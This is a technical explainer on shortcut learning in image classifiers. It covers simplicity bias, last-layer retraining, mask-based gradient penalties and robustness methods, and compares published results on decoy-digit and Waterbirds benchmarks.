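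More training data doesn't help if the spurious feature still always matches the label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and then the labels given that rule. It prefers a more complex rule only if that rule saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the extra complexity. Suppose there are two labels, and a shape rule that is always right takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule. If colour matches the label in 95 percent of examples, correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description after about 35,000 examples. At 99 percent, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 124,000 examples.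 At 100 percent there are no errors to correct, so the colour rule gives the shorter total description however many examples there are.

Under the same theory, simplicity bias can help when the spurious feature is more complex than the core feature. It becomes a problem when the spurious feature is simpler, such as a colour or a swatch, and the core feature is a shape.

### Is the core feature still inside the network?

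A network whose answers depend only on the spurious feature may still compute the core feature in its inner layers. To check, researchers freeze the trained network and fit a linear classifier that predicts the core feature from an inner layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the core feature is decodable from that layer. This test needs examples in which the two features indicate different labels, because otherwise the linear classifier could also use the spurious feature.

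Results on perfectly matched features are mixed. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the feature the network didn't favour was always much less decodable than the favoured one. After training on matched shape and colour, shape was even less decodable from two layers of one network than before training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers a theoretical reason: if simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a small network effectively loses the others. Its tests on images pairing ten digits with ten kinds of photograph gave this some support.

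*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to MNIST-CIFAR and reports a more hopeful result, that networks do generally use the photographs. Its analysis keeps only a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. This finding is hard to reconcile with the shuffling test, in which the photographs made no difference to the output, though a network could represent a feature that barely affects its answers.

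### Refitting the last layer

Even a faint core feature could be useful if the only problem is the weight the network gives it. Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train the whole network normally. They then keep the feature extractor unchanged and replace the final layer with a new one, fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

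Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, use the same procedure to measure what a network has learned. On the standard Waterbirds data, which include counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with ordinary training and 90.6 percent with group DRO. After refitting the final layer, it was 91.1 and 90.0 percent. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from better final-layer weights, which can also be obtained after ordinary training by refitting on a small balanced set.

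When a spurious feature always matches the label in training, the outcome depends on the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several datasets with no counterexamples, then refitted the last layer on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. For the control in the last column, they refitted a network that had not been trained on that dataset's core feature.

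| Training data without counterexamples | Before refitting | After refitting | Control after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 8.4 | 66.5 | not measured |
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0 | 77.3 | not measured |
| Zero or one above a seven or nine | 0 | about 99 | 92.5 |
| Zero or one above a coat or dress | 0 | about 92 | 92.1 |
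| Zero or one above a car or truck | 0 | about 61 | 61.4 |

In the last three rows the label depends on the lower image, and the control is a network trained only on the upper digits. For cars and trucks, refitting gives little more than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the feature extractor had learned almost nothing useful about them. Refitting works well for coats and dresses, but it works just as well on the control, so features learned from digits are enough to tell simple clothing apart. Only the sevens and nines give clear evidence that a network learned the core feature from perfectly confounded data while basing its answers on the spurious feature.

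The Waterbirds result needs similar caution, because most of what refitting recovers there probably comes from pretraining. The network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The control, which used those weights without any training on Waterbirds, did almost as well, though its refit used a different balanced set, so the small gap means little. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, on the standard Waterbirds data with counterexamples, refitting reached only 53.9 percent.

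Pretraining also seems to make the bias less extreme. In another run on Waterbirds without counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent, but it rose to 94 percent when the test images showed the same birds on a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but the original backgrounds overrode what it had learned. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 36.1 percent, so in these photographs the network did not simply learn one feature in place of the other.

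Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the blond men from the celebrity faces, leaving one group empty, as in the skin-lesion photographs. A network still has to learn something about hair to classify the women. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7 to 89.0 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for a network with only ImageNet pretraining. Training on the incomplete data improved the features in this case.

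### How many counterexamples are enough?

In the two-weight model, one counterexample is enough to determine w = (1, 0), but only because both inputs reach the final layer. If a feature extractor passes on only x2, the output is v·x2, with a single weight v. The ordinary examples then require 2v = 1 and the counterexample requires −2v = 1, and no value of v satisfies both. If both kinds of example count equally, the best compromise is v = 0, which makes the output 0 for every input. Adding more counterexamples would not remove the contradiction.

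In a middle case, the extractor passes on the core input but shrinks it to a hundredth of its size. The right final layer then gives it a weight of 100, which also multiplies any noise in that feature by 100, so finding that weight reliably takes more than one example. Real final layers also have far more weights to fit. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues use for photographs produces 2,048 numbers per image, so they add a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

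The smallest refits on perfectly confounded data were on Waterbirds. Each used 56 photographs from each of the four groups, 224 in total, half of them counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged ten such refits with different random draws, so they used at most 240 different counterexamples, plus the validation photographs for setting the penalty. The other refits had far more data available. The balanced set for the coloured digits came from about 6,000 images, four fifths of them counterexamples, and about 103,000 online comments were left out of the first stage and available for refitting. These experiments support the claim that a few hundred counterexamples are enough for photographs with a pretrained network, but they don't show whether ten or twenty would be enough.

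A few hundred images are too few to learn the core feature from scratch. On a balanced set of about 500 Waterbirds photographs, refitting the last layer of a network trained on the standard data gave 93.1 percent worst-group accuracy, while training all layers from scratch gave 35.6 percent. If refitting leaves accuracy near chance, as with the cars and trucks, the feature extractor has to change, which takes either many more counterexamples or another source of information.

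The order of training may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments with texture cues in which networks relied less on a cue that predicted the label poorly early in training. Later training on data rich in the shortcut could quickly undo this benefit. The two-weight model suggests one way this can happen. At w = (1, 0) the loss on the confounded data is already zero, so further training on those data changes nothing. But adding even a slight penalty on large weights pulls the solution back towards (0.2, 0.4), where the model gets every counterexample wrong. Someone who refits the last layer and later updates the network with more confounded data would therefore need to include some counterexamples.

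## What information does a region mask add?

A region mask marks the input positions in a training example that should not affect the prediction. The person who draws it claims that the correct label would stay the same if those positions changed, which adds information about cases absent from the data. On the decoy digits, the mask covers the 16 pixels of the swatch. By masking the swatch on a seven, that person claims it would still be a seven with any other shade. That image then covers all ten cells in its row of the table of labels and shades. Masks on all ten digits also cover the table's 90 empty cells, without new images or labels.

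Training can use this claim either by penalizing the network when its output is sensitive to the masked positions or by changing the masked positions and requiring the same label.

### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues take the first route. Their loss has three terms:

loss = Σ over examples n and labels k of −y_nk · log p_nk

 + λ1 · Σ over examples n and positions d of ( m_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ over labels k of log p_nk )²

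 + λ2 · Σ over weights θ_i of θ_i²

The first term is the usual classification loss. p_nk is the probability the network gives to label k on example n, and y_nk is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the term adds up −log of the probability of each example's correct label.

The second term contains the mask. The entry m_nd is 1 if position d of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The term squares this derivative and multiplies it by λ1, which penalizes sensitivity to masked pixels but not to unmasked ones. The third term is weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large weights.

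Ross and colleagues used log probabilities in their penalty because they worked best in practice. The two-label case suggests why. Let p be the probability of one label, and let s be the derivative of that label's log-odds with respect to a masked pixel. The derivative of p is then p(1 − p)·s, while the derivative of the summed log probabilities of both labels is (1 − 2p)·s. At p = 0.99 these are about 0.01·s and −0.98·s. A network soon becomes confident on its training images, so a penalty on the derivative of p would almost disappear even if the log-odds still depended heavily on the swatch.

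They also considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant region. They decided against it because those gradients should be small for the many examples far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They used a penalty instead of deleting the masked pixels because people draw masks imprecisely and a penalty leaves room for error. An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so a training set can mix masked and unmasked examples.

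The penalty adds computation to training, because each update needs the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues report that even the simplest version more than doubles memory use. They treat the gradient penalty as one case of a general loss, which is the prediction loss plus λ times the distance between an explanation of the network's output and one that the user supplies. Their own version replaces the gradient with a score for the joint contribution of a group of pixels, computed layer by layer in a single forward pass.

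### The two-weight model with a mask

In the two-weight model, the slope of the output along the spurious input x2 is just w2. Masking x2 adds λ·w2² to the loss. Without any penalty on the size of the weights, the loss is then

(w1 + 2·w2 − 1)² + λ·w2²

which is zero only at w = (1, 0), for any positive λ. The mask supplies the second equation that the data lack, w2 = 0, and so does the job of a counterexample.

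Weight decay changes this. Among the solutions with zero training loss, suppose training picks the one that minimizes w1² + w2² + λ·w2². Setting the derivatives to zero along the line w1 + 2·w2 = 1 gives

w1 = (1 + λ)/(5 + λ) and w2 = 2/(5 + λ)

On a counterexample the output is (w1 − 2·w2)·y = (λ − 3)/(5 + λ)·y, which has the right sign only if λ is greater than 3:

| λ | w1 | w2 | Output on a counterexample |
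|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60y |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33y |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.47y |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.92y |

A weak mask penalty therefore leaves the classifier wrong on every counterexample, even though training accuracy is 100 percent in every row. The λ needed to prevent this increases with the strength of the spurious input. If x2 were c·y instead of 2y, λ would have to exceed c² − 1, which is 99 for c = 10. A later section covers how to choose λ when the error doesn't show up in the validation data.

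### Changing the masked positions

The other use of a mask is to alter the marked pixels and keep the label. *"Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?" (2018)* did this on a decoy version of small clothing images, adding one, three or five copies of every training image with the decoy pixels randomized. Heo and colleagues treat the idea as a robustness problem. Their loss on an example with input x, label y and mask m is

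ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y), where no entry of ε exceeds κ in size

The mask confines the change ε to the irrelevant positions, κ limits how much each position can change, and the maximum is taken over all such changes to find the one that increases the classifier's loss most. This maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a network with millions of weights, so Heo and colleagues try three substitutes.

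*Random noise.* Draw several random changes and average their losses. This is cheap, but a random change is rarely close to the worst one.

The worst-case search starts from the training image and takes seven gradient steps that each increase the loss, staying within the allowed range. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

The *interval bounds* method replaces each masked pixel with the interval from x − κ to x + κ and computes, layer by layer, an interval certain to contain each neuron's value. The result is a lower and an upper bound on each label's score. The loss uses the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bounds for all the others, so no allowed change to the masked pixels can produce a higher loss.

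The two-weight model shows how the last of these works. The positive example has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and ordinary training finds the weights (0.2, 0.4). With κ = 4, x2 ranges from −2 to 6 and the output from −0.6 to 2.6. The lower end is the model's wrong answer on the counterexample, which training has to raise. With κ = 1, the output stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so every altered example still gets the right sign and the pressure on w2 is much weaker. The allowed range has to reach the values that the spurious feature takes when the model is used. Heo and colleagues saw this with worst-case search on their decoy digits. Worst-group accuracy was around 15 percent for κ up to 0.1, 40 percent at κ = 1, and between 51 and 59 percent for κ from 2 to 4, then fell to 43 percent at κ = 5.

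In larger networks the intervals are often too wide. If two neurons both hold the swatch's brightness, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons separately and gives a range of −1 to 1. This excess width accumulates with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks of fewer than about four layers. On the skin-lesion photographs, interval training took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, the gradient penalty 2.3 times, and worst-case search 4.9 times.

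For a linear model, adding random noise to the masked feature x2 is equivalent to penalizing the model's gradient with respect to x2. Noise of variance σ² raises the expected squared error by σ²·w2², which is the mask penalty with λ = σ². The two uses of a mask differ only when the network is nonlinear.

### Flat at the training points

The gradient penalty constrains the network's slope at the training images but not between them. In the decoy digits, the swatch's ten shades lie 25 apart, so a network's output could be flat around each shade and change sharply halfway to the next. The slope at every training image would then be zero, and so would the second term of the loss, but the network could still determine the label from the swatch alone.

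The core of Heo and colleagues' theoretical argument is that weight decay discourages a staircase-shaped function, because its steep steps need large weights. They study a regression with a core input x1 and a spurious input x2, and require the fitted function's slope along x2 to be zero at every training point. They model the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose length scale sets how quickly the functions can bend. Their first theorem shows that shifting x2 by δ still changes the prediction by an amount proportional to δ·(α/β), where α/β is the expected value of 1/(length scale)². The change is small only if the function is smooth in every direction, including the direction of the core feature.

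Their second theorem concerns training on changed inputs. It limits the change in the prediction to at most

2 · C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

where δ_max is the largest shift in x2 and f_max the largest value of the function. C is the coverage gap, the greatest distance along x2 from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained function has a low loss. If robust training covers the whole range, C is zero and the function needn't be smooth. The theorem doesn't say how small C gets in practice, which depends on the range κ and on how well the method finds the worst case.

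The proofs are less general than the takeaway. The first relies on approximations, including that the shift is small compared with the distance to the training points. A companion result for two-layer networks is that the change grows with the squared size of the weights, but the proof only gives an upper bound on the change. It shows that small weights are enough to make the gradient penalty work, but not whether they are necessary.

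Experiments support the argument. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, a three-layer network trained with the gradient penalty and no weight decay had a decision boundary that ran vertically past each training point, as it should, but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and interval training made it nearly vertical without any weight decay. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) similarly reports that, in a regression with two-layer networks, a plain penalty did not produce the required gradients on new data.

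Weight decay therefore counteracts the mask in the two-weight model, because it pulls the model back towards the larger, spurious input. In a curved network it helps the mask by flattening the steps through which the network could keep using the swatch. However, it shrinks weights regardless of their function, so it can also weaken the network's response to the digit.

The gradient penalty itself can have this side effect, because a network can lower its sensitivity to the swatch by lowering its sensitivity to everything. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) guards against this by dividing the squared gradients at the masked positions by the squared gradients at all positions. Making every gradient ten times smaller reduces the plain penalty by a factor of 100 but doesn't change the ratio.

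Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the gap between training points directly. They penalize the largest masked gradient found anywhere within a distance ε of the training image, where only the masked pixels may move:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ξ of ‖ m · ∇f(x + m·ξ) ‖, where ξ is no longer than ε

If the masked gradient stays below δ throughout that region, the output can't change by more than δ·ε within it. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, with an extra factor of 1 + ε/2.) The staircase no longer avoids the penalty, since a region that reaches from one shade to the next must contain a step. The maximum masked gradient is again hard to compute, so they use the same substitutes as before: random samples, a gradient search and interval bounds. The first two can miss the true maximum, while interval bounds overestimate it.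 In their test on decoy digits with fewer masks, the method needed no weight decay when it used interval bounds.

### When many positions carry the label

Changing the masked pixels has its own weakness, which Heo and colleagues show with a linear regression. The task is to predict a number y from D + 1 inputs. The first D are irrelevant copies of y, like the pixels of a swatch. The last is the relevant input, equal to y plus noise of variance 1/K, so a larger K means a cleaner core feature. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The best weights are then

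1/(D + K) for each irrelevant copy and K/(D + K) for the relevant input

Take K = 100, which gives the relevant input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column shows the average output when all the irrelevant copies equal −y instead of y:

| Irrelevant copies D | Weight on the relevant input | Total weight on the copies | Output on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98y |
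| 16 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72y |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.82y |

The noise is equally strong in the first and last rows, and every irrelevant input has a mask, but the model can average the noisy copies. Independent noise mostly cancels in an average, so the noise in the mean of 1,000 copies has a variance of only 0.001, and that mean predicts y better than the relevant input does. The original decoy digits, which have a 16-pixel swatch, would be a mild case.

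Adding the same random amount to all the copies would prevent this, since averaging doesn't cancel shared noise. The relevant input would then get a weight of 0.99 for any D. For a real swatch, that means giving the whole square one new random shade instead of adding noise to each pixel.

The proposition covers only random noise. It doesn't show that a gradient penalty would do better, because in this linear model a penalty with λ = 1 gives exactly the same weights. Worst-case changes don't weaken in the same way, at least in theory, because they move all D copies in the same direction by κ. This shifts the output by κ times the copies' total weight, however many copies there are. Heo and colleagues' explanation for worst-case methods is that, in practice, many irrelevant positions make the search harder and its estimate of the maximum poorer.

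Measurements on their own version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half of the image and each of its pixels reveals the label, fit this account. The gradient penalty reduced the typical sensitivity to the decoy half to 0.0023, but the network was still about a quarter as sensitive to the decoy as to the digit, so it had become insensitive to both. With interval training, the ratio was about one to twenty, but the sensitivity to the decoy was still 6.7. Adding the two losses made both the sensitivity and the ratio low, and was far more accurate than either method alone, as the next section reports.

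### How many images need a mask?

Drawing masks by hand is slow, so the number needed matters. On the toy colour images of Ross and colleagues, about 1,000 examples, five percent of the dataset, needed masks over the corners before the network switched from the corner rule to the top-middle rule. Fifty masked examples were enough when every training batch included some of them. Over a wide range of smaller penalties or fewer masks, the network used a mixture of both rules.

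Much of the difference comes from how many masked examples each batch contains. Since 1,000 examples are 5% of the dataset, the full dataset has about 20,000, and each batch had 256. With 50 masks, a random batch contains 0.64 masked examples on average, and about half of all batches contain none, so nothing in those batches trains the model against the corner rule. With 1,000 masks, the average is about 13 per batch.

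*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a result on digits with masks for an even smaller share of the training images, 189 of roughly 54,000. Each image had a decoy square in all four corners. A network that trained for one epoch without masks and 17 more with them came within 1.7 percent of its accuracy on the original digits. The decoys were always in the same places, so all 189 masks marked the same 64 pixels, which probably helps the effect spread to images without masks.

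Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of masked images on the decoy digits, with the number of images fixed. The plain gradient penalty and interval training quickly lost worst-group accuracy as masks became scarcer. Their own method with interval bounds was unaffected until no masks remained. From their experiments, they conclude that masks on 20 percent of the examples can be enough, and that the quality of the masks matters more than their number.

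A program can produce the masks when the spurious feature appears in a predictable form. For the skin-lesion photographs, Rieger and colleagues split each image into segments of similar colour and flagged those whose average colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule can label thousands of images, though it may well fail on darker skin or an unusually coloured lesion. Heo and colleagues also describe a set of 52,521 photographs in 232 classes, with masks derived from the activations of a network's neurons.

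### What a mask takes for granted

**The mask has to be right**, because nothing in the training data would correct a wrong one. Masking x1 instead of x2 in the two-weight model pushes the solution towards the purely spurious rule. Rieger and colleagues compare masks to class labels, since wrong explanations, like wrong labels, produce a wrong model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) also considers arbitrary masks, which cover neither the decoy nor the digit. On the decoy digits, such a mask leaves both the shape rule and the swatch rule unaffected.

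**The mask has to cover every position that reveals the label.** The typology's incomplete masks cover only the lower half of the swatch, so the network can still read the label from the upper half, which has the same shade, without penalty. If the two-weight model has a third input, x3 = 2y, and the mask covers x2 but not x3, a large λ drives w2 to zero but leaves the original problem with x3 in place of x2. Training again gets every counterexample wrong. On the skin-lesion photographs, Heo and colleagues note that the masks mark only the patches and don't capture all the spurious correlations in the images.

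**A mask gives information about an empty group only if changing the masked region produces an example from that group.** Every decoy digit has a swatch, so changing the masked swatches can produce every missing combination of digit and shade. In the skin-lesion photographs, only benign lesions have patches and therefore masks. Such a mask implies that a benign lesion stays benign if its patch changes or disappears. The hybrid rule, which examines the lesion only when there is no patch, satisfies this constraint because it still answers "benign" once the patch is gone. Masks on benign images therefore don't cover the empty group, malignant lesions with patches. That would take a malignant image in which the region beside the lesion changes into a patch. The gradient penalty may still reduce the network's reliance on the patch, because it also punishes changes in confidence that leave the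 label the same, but this constraint is weaker than the one on the digits.

**A mask can separate the core and spurious features only if they occupy different positions.** In a chest X-ray, the drain can lie across the diseased lung, so a generous mask over the drain would hide some of the evidence of disease. In coloured digits, the same pixels carry both colour and shape, so no mask can separate them. A later section covers this case.

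*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares three shortcuts in clothing images pasted onto photographic backgrounds: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, and a colour cast over the whole image. One shortcut at a time was made to match the label in at most 95 percent of images, so counterexamples remained. Training on extra copies that showed only the garment worked best for the corner square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the garment.

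Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether a network that appears to ignore the masked region really does. Penalties on the region outside the garment raised the share of the network's measured sensitivity that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average, against up to 4.8 points for the garment-only copies. They chose each method's strength by its accuracy on these same test images, which inflates the results for every method, so poor tuning does not explain the small gain from the penalties. A low gradient in the masked region shows that training has satisfied the penalty, but finding out whether the network's answers still depend on that region requires changing its pixels.

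**Penalizing a network for using one rule does not teach it another.** When Ross and colleagues penalized the corners in the toy colour images, accuracy was lower than without a mask until there were enough training examples. They suggest that the top-middle rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all have different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can share a colour in only four. When everything except the corners was penalized, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000.

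A mask over the spurious feature therefore only narrows the choice of rules. The network may still fail to learn the core feature if it is hard to learn from the available examples. If another easy feature also matches every label, the network may learn that one instead, and it would need its own mask. A mask over everything but the core feature rules out these other features too, but it requires someone to know where the core feature is in every masked image, not just where one known artefact is.

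## What do the decoy-digit experiments show, and do they carry over to photographs?

Several different datasets are called Decoy MNIST. CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), Rieger and colleagues' penalty on a pixel group's joint contribution, scores 97.2 percent on one of them and 14.5 percent on another. All the datasets add a decoy to the handwritten digits that reveals the label in training but not in the test. They differ in how much of the image the decoy fills, where it can appear and what it shows in the test images.

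### Versions of the dataset

In the original version by Ross and colleagues, a grey 4 × 4 swatch sits in one random corner, and its shade is random in the test images. Rieger and colleagues also add a grey patch to one random corner. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, put a 4 × 4 square in all four corners and report the experiment with 189 masked images described in the previous section. *Learning to Look* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to guide a network's attention, describes grey patches on the image boundary that link the digit to the patch's "location or intensity". The patch's location could help a network only if it differed between digits, which would be a different shortcut from shade alone.

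Heo and colleagues changed the task much more. Their decoy fills one half of the image and the digit is in the other, with the sides chosen at random. In the test images, each digit appears with the decoy for a different digit.

The table gives accuracy in percent on test images whose decoys don't follow the training rule. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source | Decoy | Trained on plain digits | Ordinary training with decoys | With a mask penalty |
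|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Swatch in one corner | 96 | 55 | about 96 |
| Rieger and colleagues | Patch in one corner | – | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | Squares in four corners | 98.7 | 72.5 | 97.0 |
| *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | Corner square | 98.8 | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| Heo and colleagues | Half of the image | – | 15.1 | 72.5 |

The last column shows the gradient penalty in every row except that of Bekkemoen and Langseth, who push activations at the decoys' positions towards zero in the network's last convolutional layer. Ross and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons. Rieger and colleagues, like Bekkemoen and Langseth, used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The spread from 55 to 78.9 percent in the corner versions may come from the network, the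 length of training or the decoys, and no experiment separates their effects.

### Swatches in the corner

Ross and colleagues' network got 99.6 percent of the decoy training images right, more than the 98 percent it reached on plain training digits, because the swatch helps with untidy handwriting. Its accuracy fell to 55 percent in the test, where the swatch's shade was random. A network that used only the swatch would have scored about 10 percent, since a random shade matches the digit one time in ten, so this one must have used the digit's shape a good deal. Ross and colleagues suggest that the decoy rule isn't especially simple here and the digit rule isn't especially complex. With masks over all the swatches, the network matched its accuracy on plain digits.

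Rieger and colleagues repeated the comparison over 30 training runs. On average, ordinary training reached 60.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.1, while the gradient penalty reached 99.0, CDEP 97.2 and expected gradients 97.8. Expected gradients is a related penalty that averages the gradient over many points between the image and some reference images. The three penalties are within two points of each other, so this dataset gives little reason to prefer one.

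CDEP was also slower than the gradient penalty and used more memory (0.068 against 0.046 gigabytes). One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds with ordinary training, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP's advantage appears in larger, pretrained networks when only the last layers are trained.

Rieger and colleagues call the task relatively simple, because the decoys are always in the corners and don't overlap with anything else. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, and the corners are normally blank, so a network can ignore the corners in every image without losing information about the digit.

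Bekkemoen and Langseth did not train a control network for the same 17 extra epochs without masks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from 72.5 to 97.0 percent came from the masks. A separate measurement supports the masks' role. Bekkemoen and Langseth covered small parts of the test images one at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The decoys accounted for 18.1 percent of the total change before training with masks and 5.0 percent after.

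*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compares six methods on decoy digits and on decoy clothing, which has the same kind of decoy on small pictures of garments. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over five runs:

| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary training with decoys | 78.9 | 58.3 |
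| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Penalty on gradients in the last convolutional layer | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| Penalty with influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| Reward for using the relevant region | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| Extra copies with altered decoys | 98.9 | 87.7 |

On the digits, every method comes within about two points of the accuracy of a network trained without decoys. On the clothing images, rewarding the network for using the garment gives the same accuracy as ordinary training, presumably because the network can use the garment and the decoy together. CDEP recovers a little over half of the lost accuracy, and the gradient penalty recovers all of it. A good score on corner-swatch digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on harder data.

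The typology also measures how strongly different explanation methods mark the decoy as important. Training with the gradient penalty on the digits reduces the input-gradient score on the decoy from 23.1 percent to 0.0. The score from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, falls only from 59.8 percent to 32.1. The zero is expected because training penalized input gradients on the decoy. The 32.1 doesn't show that the network still relies on the decoy, since the network is as accurate as one trained without decoys. Accuracy on changed decoys is a better test than these explanation scores.

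### A decoy that fills half the image

Heo and colleagues built their version because every method did equally well on the corner decoys. They trained a fully connected network on it, and their results, averaged over three runs, look very different. The second column of numbers shows each method's accuracy on its worst digit.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 | 10.5 |
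| Group DRO | 64.1 | 28.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Random noise on the decoy | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Worst-case changes to the decoy | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

Part of the gap between 55 percent in the original and 15.1 percent here comes from the test. A network that uses only the decoy is right by chance one time in ten when the shades are random, but never when the decoy always belongs to another digit.

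That doesn't explain why the gradient penalty stops at 72.5 percent. Heo and colleagues point to the amount of spurious information, since every pixel in the decoy half reveals the label. A small calculation shows how this weakens the penalty. Suppose D input values always share the same spurious signal, and the network gives them a total weight W, spread evenly. Each value then has the weight W/D, and the penalty adds up D squared gradients:

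D · (W/D)² = W²/D

The effect on the output is W for any D, but the penalty shrinks as D grows. With 16 swatch pixels and W = 1, the penalty is 0.0625. The network of Heo and colleagues takes 2,352 input values (28 × 28 pixels in three colour channels), so a decoy half has 1,176. If all of them carry the signal, the penalty is 0.00085, about 73 times smaller, and λ would have to be about 73 times larger to compensate.

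In a separate test of the settings, raising λ from 5 to 10 increased average accuracy from 39.2 to 64.1 percent, but accuracy fell to 49.1 percent at λ = 20 and was between 48 and 50 percent from λ = 100 to 1,000. As the previous section described, a strong penalty also makes the network insensitive to the digit itself.

Swapping the sides of the digit and decoy probably matters too. A network can't ignore a fixed set of positions, because each position holds part of the digit in some images and part of the decoy in others, so it must first work out which half is the decoy. Heo and colleagues note that the swap makes the task harder, but they changed the decoy's size, its position and the test images at once, so nobody knows how much each change contributes.

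The combination of worst-case changes and the gradient penalty is much less accurate when either part is almost switched off. With worst-case changes of up to κ = 3 for each pixel and λ = 1, average accuracy is 96.9 percent. It falls to 75.5 percent if λ is lowered to 0.0001, and to 59.5 percent if κ is lowered to 0.0001 instead. It stays above 95 percent when λ varies from 0.1 to 1.5 or κ from 1 to 4. Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images whose decoys were mismatched like those in the test, an advantage that a later section discusses.

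The choice of penalty also matters. Worst-case training reached 84.8 percent with CDEP and 80.5 percent with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. In a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, worst-case training did no better with a penalty on the network's attention (63.1 percent) than without one (64.6 percent). So the 96.9 percent holds only for the two pairings with the gradient penalty, in one small, fully connected network.

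Ghitu and colleagues criticize the pairing of interval bounds with the gradient penalty, because the penalty still acts only at the training images. Their own method extends the penalty to a region around each image, and it raised accuracy by 6 points on average over the best earlier methods. That average covers decoy digits, an artificial medical dataset and three real ones, so the gain on the digits alone could be larger or smaller.

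### Group DRO's 64.1 percent

Group DRO should do no better than ordinary training on perfectly confounded data because, as explained earlier, every group with examples in it already fits the decoy rule. Yet Heo and colleagues report that it scored 64.1 percent, 49 points more than ordinary training.

The groups used in group DRO don't explain its gain. Heo and colleagues measure worst-group accuracy across the ten digits, but they don't say which groups they used for training. If the groups were the ten digits, the method only gave more weight to digits with a high loss. If they were all the pairs of digit and decoy, most groups were empty. Either way, the network saw no training image whose decoy indicated the wrong digit.

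A different training path could lead to a different network, but a gain this large would be surprising. Group DRO often relies on strong weight decay, but Heo and colleagues tuned weight decay for ordinary training and, unless they say otherwise, used the same value for the other methods.

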